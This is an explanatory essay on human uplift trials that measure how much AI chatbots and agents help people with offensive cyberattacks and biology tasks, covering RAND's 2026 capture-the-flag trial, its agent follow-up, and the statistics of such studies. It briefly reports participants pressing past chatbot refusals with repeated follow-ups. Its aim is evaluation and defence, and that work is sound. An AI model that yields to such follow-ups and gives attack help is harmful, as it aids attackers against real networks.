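# Benjamin Sperisen on human uplift studies as a way to measure dangerous AI capabilities

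## What a human uplift study measures

A human uplift study is an experiment, usually a randomised trial, that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. One group attempts a task with the AI, a comparable group attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results. Researchers have run such experiments on programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff to test whether AI makes them more productive. Researchers also use this design for dangerous-capability assessments, which test whether an AI system could help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of the most capable models, that state laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations, and that developers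 have tied voluntary commitments to the results.

Benjamin Sperisen, a senior economist at the American research organisation RAND, co-wrote two 2026 reports on AI and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, commissioned the trial, and RAND published the results on 28 May, with Sperisen third among ten authors. The sequel, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), followed on 25 June, with Sperisen first among four authors. It reports that AI agents given the same challenges solved all of them. Before RAND, Sperisen was a research scientist at Amazon and an assistant professor of economics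 at Tulane University. He describes his academic research as game theory, particularly repeated games and reputation, and EconPapers' *Details about Benjamin Sperisen* lists two working papers on reputation under limited memory.

The tasks in both reports are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a common kind of security exercise. The solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves that the break-in worked. The RAND team built its trial around attack chains, sequences of steps that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. People in the trial who had AI used it as a chatbot. They asked questions, read the replies and carried out the attack themselves. An AI agent, by contrast, runs commands and uses tools itself, then continues based on the results. An experiment with a chatbot therefore still partly measures the person's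 own skill and persistence, which may hardly matter with an agent.

### Uplift and the counterfactual

Suppose a novice with a chatbot breaks into a test server. The chatbot made the difference only if the same novice would have failed without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the novice cannot make the same attempt both with and without the chatbot. Repeating the test the next day without the chatbot does not solve the problem, because the novice has already seen the server.

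Statisticians handle this with what they call the potential outcomes framework, on which, as Paskov and colleagues explain, randomised trials in every field rest. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result with AI access, and Y(0), the result without it. The difference between them is the effect on that person, and it stays hidden, because only one of the two ever happens. The average over a group is a more modest target:

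uplift = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

If the outcome is success or failure, scored 1 or 0, each average is a success rate and the uplift is measured in percentage points. In an invented group of 100 people, 20 would capture the flag either way, 15 only with AI, 5 only without it (because the chatbot misleads them), and 60 would fail regardless. So 35 succeed with AI and 25 without it, an uplift of 10 percentage points. But the AI changed the result for 20 people, making it worse for 5 of them, and we can't tell from the averages who those people are.

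Both averages still need estimating, and random assignment is what makes that possible. UK AISI, explaining its own trial of AI at work, describes two comparable groups from the same population, only one of which receives the AI. The group without it is the control group. When a lottery decides who goes where, talent, patience and past experience have no bearing on the assignment, so the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the AI group would have achieved without AI. Written out, the gap that researchers observe has two parts:

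observed gap = effect of AI on the people who had it + (how those people would have done without AI − how the control group did)

Randomisation makes the part in brackets zero on average. Any single trial will still have some imbalance by chance, which tends to be larger when the groups are smaller.

When people choose their own group, the bracket can be large. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF contest on the Hack The Box training platform, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams working with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73 per cent of the AI teams completed a challenge, against 46 per cent of the human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). That 27-point difference is not a reliable measure of uplift, because the teams chose their own category, and people who enter a hacking contest with a working agent setup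 may well have been more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

Another solution is to compare people with themselves, which removes the effect of differences in talent. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) contains an earlier cyber uplift study in which 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and Llama 3 405b, Meta's language model. But the hour with AI always came second, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results, and any difference in difficulty between the two challenges could be mistaken for an effect of the model. A randomised control group working through the same tasks over the same period avoids both problems.

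### What organisations mean by "uplift"

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), found that leading organisations define "uplift" in conflicting ways. In an earlier RAND paper, the term covered any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. UK AISI tied uplift studies to how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic had a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

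Kelly and colleagues also distinguish uplift from "treatment effect", the usual statistical term for what a trial estimates. A treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative, whereas "uplift" implies an improvement. Paskov and colleagues agree and call "human uplift study" a misnomer, citing an experiment on software developers in which AI access did not raise performance, but they keep the name because the field has settled on it. It makes sense to let uplift be negative, because a definition that allows only improvement assumes part of what the study is meant to test.

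Researchers also report uplift in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several weapons-related studies, some of which report a difference between averages while others report a ratio, such as 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The two measures can make the same result look very different. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent is a ratio of 3 and a gain of two percentage points, while a rise from 60 to 80 per cent is a ratio of only 1.33 and a gain of twenty points. Anyone estimating how many more attacks would succeed needs both underlying rates, because a ratio alone doesn't show how common success was to begin with.

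### Why measure people at all

Testing an AI system by itself is usually cheaper than recruiting people, and it is good enough for many purposes. Recruiting people can be worth the expense because a model's correct answer may make no difference to the user, for at least two reasons. The user might have found the same answer through a search engine, in which case the model passes the test but provides no uplift. Or the user might be unable to apply the answer, because they can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one or adapt a command when the server returns an unexpected error. Marginal uplift is the difference between a person's result with AI and the result the same kind of person would get without it, so it accounts for both possibilities, which model-only evaluations miss.

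The clearest evidence that this happens comes from biology. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. According to the study's summary, the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), yet the models working alone often beat the novices they were assisting. Testing only the models would therefore have overestimated what these novices could do with AI, and the novices' results underestimate what the models can do.

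In a physical laboratory, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through molecular biology tasks. Half had the internet, and half had the internet plus AI models from mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage for the AI group in completing the full set of core tasks, though the results leaned in its favour. The difficulty of conveying practical laboratory skill in text may partly explain this result, but the models also made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. The researchers also found that models from 2026 gave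 more accurate advice.

A small measured uplift may be due to bad advice or to the user's difficulty in acting on the advice. The trial measures only the combined effect, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find the cause. The cause matters for forecasting, because a better model could fix bad advice fairly quickly, while the user's clumsiness might persist.

### Bottleneck tasks

Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on key bottleneck tasks, where marginal uplift could fairly quickly increase the number of successful attacks. If every step in an attack must succeed, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance applies to attackers who have got that far. In an invented chain of three steps with success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of completing all three is 0.081, and the third step is the bottleneck.

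| Change to the chain | Step success rates | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 8.1% |
| First step becomes certain | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 9.0% |
| Last step improves by the same ten points | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 16.2% |
| Last step rises to one half | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 40.5% |

Help that makes the first step certain adds ten percentage points at that step but less than one point to the overall success rate. Adding ten points at the last step doubles the number of successful attacks, and raising that step's success rate to one half multiplies the number by five. The overall gain from one extra point at a step equals the product of the success rates at all the other steps, so a point adds the most at the weakest step. Here, a point at the last step adds 0.81 of a point overall, while a point at the first adds only 0.09. An evaluation that averaged a model's helpfulness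 across all three steps would miss this difference, because it would give the same score to a model that made the first step certain and one that added ten points to the last.

Running the whole chain and comparing the two groups among people who reach the bottleneck at the last step can give a misleading result, because AI access may have changed who gets there. If a chatbot helps weak novices complete the early steps, the AI group will have more of them at the bottleneck than the control group. The chatbot can then look useless at that step even if it helps every one of them. Random assignment balanced the groups at the start of the chain, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who reach the last step are comparable. A cleaner design starts everyone at the bottleneck, with the earlier steps already done for them.

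Righetti, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), uses the same logic to estimate risk. He breaks a lone attacker's attempt to start an epidemic into stages, including how many people have the relevant background, what share could make the virus, what share would try and how likely an outbreak is to spread. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent, and also helps with planning the attack. His estimate of the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. Part of this increase comes from the scenario's assumption that more people would try, and his 90 per cent range for the higher estimate is wide, from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Still, the exercise shows why judging how alarming a trial result is requires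 a model of the whole attack.

An economist would find much of this familiar. The control group supplies a counterfactual, the gain from one more point at a given step is a marginal effect, and the bottleneck is like a binding constraint, the one shortage that limits output however plentiful everything else is. Medical researchers also use counterfactuals, and engineers also deal with bottlenecks, so attributing the framing to Sperisen's background as an economist is only a loose interpretation of the reports.

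The chain also leaves out how many people attempt an attack. The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, so if AI doubled the attempts and the success rate stayed at 8.1 per cent, successful attacks would double too. Aguirre and colleagues raise a version of this concern when they urge AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, because they saw the strongest uplift for novices at the first questions of each chain. They suspect that AI access gave those novices some mixture of basic skill and motivation to keep going. A trial can measure the effect on motivation only among people who have already agreed to take part. It cannot measure how many others would begin an attack because a chatbot made it look feasible, and recruiting more participants would not change that.

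## Choosing the comparison: participants, baseline and AI access

The RAND trial was about attackers with less skill than an expert in offensive security research. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues had 157 participants from different skill tiers work on three attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker in). Half the participants had AI and half did not. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

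Each of these choices affects which question the trial answers. Paskov and colleagues asked practitioners about them in July and August 2025, just before the trial began. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16 who had run or were running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings mostly reflect outside researchers' experience. The team also released the work as a RAND working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in a series that does not require formal peer review. Interviewees repeatedly pointed out that a randomised trial needs a stable treatment and a clear alternative to it, but AI products change within months and people use them for more and more tasks.

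### Who stands in for the attacker

Researchers can't recruit real cybercriminals, so they recruit students, professionals or other volunteers, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. A volunteer who is stuck after three hours loses little by giving up, while a criminal who expects a ransom might keep going.

Dividing the sample into tiers at least separates two questions. Results for novices bear on whether AI could turn people who can't attack at all into attackers. Results for technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background, bear on whether AI makes moderately skilled people more dangerous. A single average would depend heavily on whom the researchers recruited. For example, if AI added 12 percentage points to novices' success rate and 2 points to that of technical participants, an evenly split sample would show an uplift of 7 points, while a sample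 with four novices for every technical participant would show 10.

The sorting also has to be accurate. If a fifth of the people in each tier belonged in the other, the same trial would show uplifts of 10 and 4 points, a difference of six points instead of the true ten. Aguirre and colleagues do not say in their summary of the trial whether they sorted people by a test, by qualifications or by self-report, so it is hard to judge how much missorting to expect.

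Skill at hacking is also different from skill with a chatbot. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can measure skill with AI when they recruit, or adjust for it in the analysis. They can also randomize experienced and inexperienced AI users separately, so that the groups being compared have a similar mix. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of a hacking contest, surveyed participants beforehand about their CTF experience and AI use, and logged their exchanges with the assistant. Aguirre and colleagues do not mention a comparable measure in their summary. Without one, a small uplift among novices could mean either that the chatbots couldn't help much or that the novices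 didn't know how to prompt them.

Paskov and colleagues also list introductory training for everyone as a remedy, but it shifts the trial from estimating what people do with AI today towards estimating what they could do after a few years' practice. One interviewee complained that people often confuse the two estimates, and said that decisions about releasing a model usually depend on the longer-term one.

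### What the control group could use

Aguirre and colleagues describe their control groups in the summary only as lacking AI access. That could mean no outside help, or ordinary internet access without chatbots. The summary also omits how they handled search engines, many of which now show an AI-written answer above the results. Active Site defined the baseline for its laboratory trial more precisely. Its control group could use websites, search, online videos and courses, and read forums, but could not email or message anyone for help.

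Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete a challenge without help, 20 per cent with a conventional search engine, 24 per cent with a search engine that adds AI summaries, and 30 per cent with a chatbot and ordinary internet access.

| Baseline | Control group's success rate | Uplift from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 5% | 25 points |
| Conventional web search | 20% | 10 points |
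| Web search with AI summaries | 24% | 6 points |

All three results would be correct, but they measure different things. The 25 points include what a novice could have learned from a free tutorial, so they overstate what the chatbot adds for anyone with internet access. The 10 points measure what AI as a whole adds to the older internet. The 6 points measure what a chatbot adds for someone who already gets some AI help from a search engine, which is probably closest to an ordinary user's situation now. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an even stronger baseline may be appropriate, because attackers can already use models that other companies have released.

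Updating the baseline as technology improves has its own drawback, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If four successive models each raise success by 5 points over the one before, four trials that each use the previous model as the baseline will each show a gain of only 5 points, although success has risen by 20. Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the current one would avoid this, but would require recruiting another group. Paskov and colleagues report a more limited proposal for researchers to agree on standard control conditions for common settings and specify which tools or ways of working the AI replaces.

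The control group also has to keep to the rules. In a drug trial, as one interviewee pointed out, patients in the control group probably can't get hold of the drug, but anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Some people in the AI group may also ignore the tool they have. If AI helps its users equally in both groups, and belonging to a group has no other effect, then:

observed gap = (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI) × effect of using AI

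If using AI has an effect of 10 points, and 90 per cent of the AI group and 20 per cent of the control group use it, the measured difference between the groups is 7 points. Such leakage pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters for the RAND trial because most of its completion estimates were statistically insignificant. Aguirre and colleagues' summary does not describe how they checked compliance, so readers of it can't rule out that leakage partly explains those results.

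The practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study for participants who admit to cheating. They also suggested removing the people who broke the rules, but this is risky because the control participants who cheat may be the most determined ones. Dropping them would then leave a weaker control group and make the AI look more helpful than it was. Paying for good results makes volunteers try harder, as a real attacker would, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

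### Completion, progress and speed

Completing a whole attack chain is the outcome closest to actual harm, but researchers may have very few successes to compare. The main outcome in Active Site's trial was completing a laboratory workflow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of participants completed it with AI and 6.6 per cent with the internet alone (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

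Measuring progress through a chain provides more information, because it counts the three questions someone answers before getting stuck. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason, and the RAND team did so by dividing its chains into questions. But partial progress may be harmless, as when an attacker finds a way into a network but can't do anything there.

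Speed matters to an attacker who would succeed anyway and could use the time saved on another target. But Aguirre and colleagues compare times among people who completed a challenge, and AI can change who completes it, as it can at a bottleneck. If ten people finish in two hours without AI and in one hour with it, and ten others finish only with AI, after seven hours, the average time among those who finish is two hours without AI and four hours with it. AI then appears to double the time even though it slowed nobody down.

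None of these measures covers attacks the researchers didn't assign. All three RAND chains test technical work, but many real break-ins begin with tricking an employee into giving away a password. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on the others.

### Onboarding and execution

Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' stronger uplift on the first questions "onboarding" uplift, and contrast it with an "execution" boost, which would help on every question. In a hypothetical series of five questions, 40 per cent of novices without AI answer the first question, and 80 per cent of those who answer one question go on to answer the next. Onboarding help raises the first rate to 60 per cent and leaves the second unchanged. Execution help multiplies both rates by about 1.08.

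| Share of novices who have answered | Without AI | With onboarding help | With execution help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| Question 2 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 37.6% |
| Question 3 | 25.6% | 38.4% | 32.7% |
| Question 4 | 20.5% | 30.7% | 28.3% |
| Question 5 | 16.4% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

Both kinds of help lead to the same completion rate, so a trial that recorded only completion couldn't tell them apart. But along the way, the gap over the control group shrinks from 20 points to about 8 with onboarding help and grows from about 3 points to 8 with execution help.

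This pattern is harder to interpret when the later questions are very difficult. If only 30 per cent of people get from each question to the next, the same execution help also produces a shrinking gap, from 3.4 points at the first question to 2.1 at the second and 1.0 at the third, because so few people in either group get further that there is little room for a difference. Most participants struggled with the RAND chains, which may explain some of the concentration of uplift at the start. Ratios would help to separate the two explanations. With onboarding help, the AI group's success rate stays at 1.5 times the control group's, while with execution help the ratio rises from question to question. However, ratios between very small success rates are unreliable.

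If the onboarding effect is real, its cause also matters. A chatbot might teach beginners the first few commands, or it might keep discouraged beginners from quitting. Because of the second possibility, Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But participants in such a trial know whether they have AI, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried that people's expectations of AI affect the results. Novices randomly assigned to work without AI may give up early out of disappointment, which would make it look as if the chatbot had motivated the other group. Recording how long each person kept trying would show the difference in persistence, but not whether the chatbot or the disappointment caused it.

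### Refusals and changing models

The chatbots in the trial had safeguards that made them refuse some requests. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people, or about 16, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient, as one would expect with a time limit.

The trial therefore measured the products as the developers offered them, which is the right measure of what publicly available chatbots add to the threat. It probably underestimates, by an unknown amount, what the same models could contribute without safeguards, for example if someone stole a model and removed its safeguards. Comparing the participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not reveal that amount, because people who get further into an attack may make more alarming requests and so meet more refusals. The participants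 who met refusals could even have better results. Randomly assigning a third group to use the same models without safeguards would solve this problem, but the developers would have to supply those versions.

A different model, or a later version of the same one, may refuse different things. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, had seen a model start refusing more often after an update that kept the model's name but left the researchers without access to the earlier version. The RAND trial lasted long enough for this to matter. If the researchers ran both groups side by side throughout, an update wouldn't make the comparison unfair, but the result would be an average over several versions of each product, as well as over several models. Even if each person had used only one of the five named models, with equal numbers using each, there would have been only about 16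 people per model, and fewer within each skill tier.

Paskov and colleagues propose that developers guarantee researchers a fixed model version for the length of a study and label every version clearly. Researchers would then know which version the participants had used, but their results could still become outdated as new models came out. They can rerun an automated test on each new model, but a new uplift trial needs new participants because the previous ones have already seen the challenges.

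## What a trial of 157 people can and cannot detect

Since researchers can't rerun an uplift trial on the same people, the number they recruit the first time matters a lot. The RAND trial, with 157 participants, was larger than most. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median sample was 110 people, and only three studies had more than 1,000. But 157 people is still a small sample for measuring a moderate change in success rates, especially once researchers split it into skill tiers.

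### Completion of the attack chains

Aguirre and colleagues report that their estimates of uplift in completing the three attack chains were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when AI made no difference. Whether 18 points is enough depends on how many people are behind the figure. Aguirre and colleagues' summary gives neither the size of each tier nor any margins of error, so the calculation here is only an illustration. If the two tiers were equally large, each would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. Suppose 38 per cent of the novices with AI completed the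 chain (about 15 people), against 20 per cent of those without it (about 8). The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance between one such trial and the next, is:

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 39 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 39) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −2 to +38 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true uplift. This interval includes zero, so the result is statistically insignificant, but that does not show that there was no uplift. The interval also includes 30 points, which would mean that AI more than doubled the number of novices who succeed.

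Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If AI really raised novices' success from 20 to 38 per cent, a trial with 39 people per group would give a significant result only about 42 per cent of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which requires roughly this many people per group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

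Here p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI, and the 7.85 comes from setting 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 39 |
| 20% | 38% | 96 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 2% | 6% | about 370 |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of detecting. With 39 people per group and a success rate of 20 per cent without AI, it is about 29 percentage points. Combining the tiers to get about 78 people per group lowers it only to about 20 percentage points.

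Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 39 people per group, a gap has to reach about 20 points to be significant. If the true uplift were 10 points, any significant positive estimate would be at least twice the true uplift.

The evidence that AI helped novices more than technical participants is weaker still. The two estimates differ by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference combines the margins on both estimates. If technical participants went from 50 to 55 per cent in the same illustration, the interval for the difference would run from about −17 to +43 points. Detecting a true difference of 13 points with 80 per cent power would take about 415 people in each of the four groups, or 1,660 in total.

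Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" and suggest that it may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most. But in the NeuroGrid hacking contest, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents and less-skilled teams did worse, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest doesn't refute skill-levelling, because its teams chose their own category and used agents instead of chatbots, but it is a reason not to base a forecast on the RAND trial's 13 points.

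### The floor effect on the harder chains

When a task is so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, comparing the groups provides very little information, a problem known as a floor effect. Suppose AI tripled the success rate on a hard chain from 2 to 6 per cent, an increase that would matter a great deal to people defending real networks. With 78 people per group, the researchers would expect about two completions without AI and five with it, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide. They would need about 370 people per group to detect such an increase reliably.

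Even with a floor effect, the RAND trial gives some information about absolute success rates. If none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, a true success rate above about 4 per cent would be hard to reconcile with the result. So the trial supports the claim that people like its participants, with 2025 chatbots and eight hours, rarely completed the harder chains. Sperisen and colleagues rely on that claim in the sequel. It doesn't require a control group, and the trial supports it much better than any claim about how much the chatbots helped on those chains.

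### Speed, several outcomes and several models

Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster than those without. Among technical participants, they were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues say that these results are not statistically significant either. The samples are also smaller because they exclude everybody who didn't finish. In the illustration above, the novices' figure for the easiest chain would be based on 23 people.

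As in the earlier example, comparing only finishers can hide a gain in speed when AI enables slower novices to finish. It can also show a gain that isn't real. Suppose that without AI, five novices finish in two hours and five in seven, an average of 4.5 hours. In a similar group with AI, the faster five still take two hours, but bad advice keeps the slower five from finishing within the eight-hour limit. AI sped nobody up and stopped half the group from finishing, but the average among finishers is now two hours, so AI appears to make novices more than twice as fast.

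Counting the people who ran out of time as having taken all eight hours would raise the AI group's average to five hours and remove the illusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report on Active Site's laboratory trial, uses a similar measure that includes non-finishers by counting their time up to the end of the study. The AI group averaged about 33 days on the task of growing cells in culture and the internet group about 39, a difference of 6 days with an interval of 1 to 11. This difference is more reliable than a ratio among finishers, but participants worked on several tasks at once, so it also reflects the order in which they did them.

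Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. Three chains and two tiers give six completion estimates, and looking at speed or individual questions would add more. If AI had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that makes real effects harder to detect. With 39 people per group and six tests, the simplest correction raises the gap needed for significance from about 20 points to about 27.

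Active Site's researchers did not correct for multiple tests across their secondary outcomes. They argued that each task measured a distinct skill, so a correction would be too conservative. Their choice is defensible if readers treat every task as a separate question, but less so if they pick out the most striking result. The 6-day advantage was the only significant result among six comparisons of average time.

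Combining several AI models in one group can also hide a strong effect. If equal numbers of people use five models, and one model raises success by 30 percentage points while the other four raise it by 5 each, the average uplift is 10 points. With a starting success rate of 20 per cent, a trial would need about 290 people per group to detect that average, but only about 36 per group to detect the effect of the strongest model alone. The average is useful for estimating the uplift to people who use whichever chatbot they happen to have. But an attacker can choose a model, and the 30-point uplift is the relevant figure for one who chooses well.

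### The biology trial

Active Site's trial was almost the same size and had the same problem with hard tasks. The researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the main sequence of three tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90 per cent power. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. In the trial itself, five of the 76 people with the internet alone and four of the 77 with AI completed the sequence.

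*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial as underpowered. A recalculation using the success rate observed in the internet group gave the trial about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures), and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and so needs fewer people than a test that could also detect a decline.

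The main result is more informative about the difference between the groups' success rates than about their ratio. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so a gain anywhere near the planned 21.6 points is implausible. But the AI group's success rate could have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't enable a large share of such novices to complete the work in eight weeks, but poor evidence about whether the models multiplied a small number of successes.

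To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a mild assumption about plausible effects and updates it with the results. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, and it accounts for differences in participants' ability. The researchers estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range.

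This estimate is for a single task. The model's estimate for the actual three-task sequence was only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), whereas a 1.42-fold gain on each of three tasks in a row would make completing all three nearly three times as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding that overturns the main result.

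They also tested whether prior biology experience, prior use of language models or reasoning ability changed the effect of AI. None clearly did. Only cell culture had enough successes for the tests, and everyone in the trial was a novice, so we can learn little from this about differences between novices and technically skilled people.

### Remedies

More participants would help with all of this, but halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using staggered product launches, where a company gives some users a tool before others. That could provide large samples for studies of ordinary work, but it is hard to see how it would work for cyberattacks, because attackers don't report their results. A larger sample also wouldn't fix self-selection of the kind seen in NeuroGrid.

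Easier tasks let a trial detect the same effect with fewer people. Detecting a doubling of the odds of success takes about 1,220 people per group if 2 per cent succeed without AI, but only about 140 if 30 per cent do. To find tasks of the right difficulty, Active Site's researchers recommend larger pilot studies. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed using AI agents in pilots, which could expose badly designed tasks cheaply. But agents would be a poor guide to what humans find difficult, since they later solved the challenges that the RAND participants had failed to solve. An easier task may also be less relevant to real attacks, which is another reason to test the bottleneck in a hard chain of steps separately.

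Graded outcomes let researchers keep the full chain and still learn from people who don't finish. In the earlier example of onboarding help, detecting the 20-point gain at the first question would take about 95 people per group, compared with about 375 for the 8-point gain at the fifth. Active Site's researchers tracked 22 steps across four tasks and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. These 21 results are far from independent, because the same people appear at successive steps and an early lead carries forward. From their model, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

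Giving each person several tasks has a similar drawback, because a talented participant will tend to do well on every attempt. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (slang for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's code is "script kiddies") had 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight small hacking tasks. Those with AI-generated code got nearly one step further on average. If results from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, and each person worked either always with AI or always without it, the 101 attempts would provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones.

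Pre-registration, where researchers publish their planned outcomes and analysis before seeing the results, prevents them from choosing the most flattering of many comparisons afterwards and makes later changes visible, but it doesn't add statistical power. Active Site's researchers replaced their planned statistical test because there were too few successes for it, and lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study ended. They made both changes before they knew who was in which group, so neither could have favoured the AI. One interviewee also wanted researchers to pre-register what different results would imply for the real world, and to report the size of an effect instead of testing only its direction.

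Shared tasks would let separate teams combine their data. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard uplift benchmarks for offensive cyber operations, and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed that organisations contribute to common task libraries. Three trials with 39 novices per group would together have 117 per group, more than the 96 needed to detect a rise from 20 to 38 per cent. The pooled result would be easy to interpret only if the trials also used similar participants, baselines and models. Trials run a year apart would probably use very different models, and the average could understate what the newest one adds.

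## How uplift trials compare with tests of the AI alone

In their June 2026 follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's CTF challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than US$20 in model usage fees. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to get around hung processes. People in the trial had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, but almost none finished the harder challenges.

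Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The re-test is strong evidence about the agent but weaker evidence about novices, because it did not randomly assign novices to use the agent.

### From the agent's success to the novice's

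The trial gives good evidence that novices almost never complete the harder chains without AI. Novices are unlikely to have become much better at hacking between January and April 2026, so the lack of a new control group hardly matters for those chains. It matters more for the easiest chain, which some people may have been able to finish without AI.

The novices' success rate with the agent is unknown. The four people who wrote the follow-up had all worked on the trial, so they knew the challenges and knew that each had a solution. Even when a prompt contains no expertise, experience can help the person using the agent judge whether a silent process has hung or is still working, and whether it is worth trying again. In a CTF, the flag at least proves that the attack worked, but on a real network a novice might have to rely on the agent's report.

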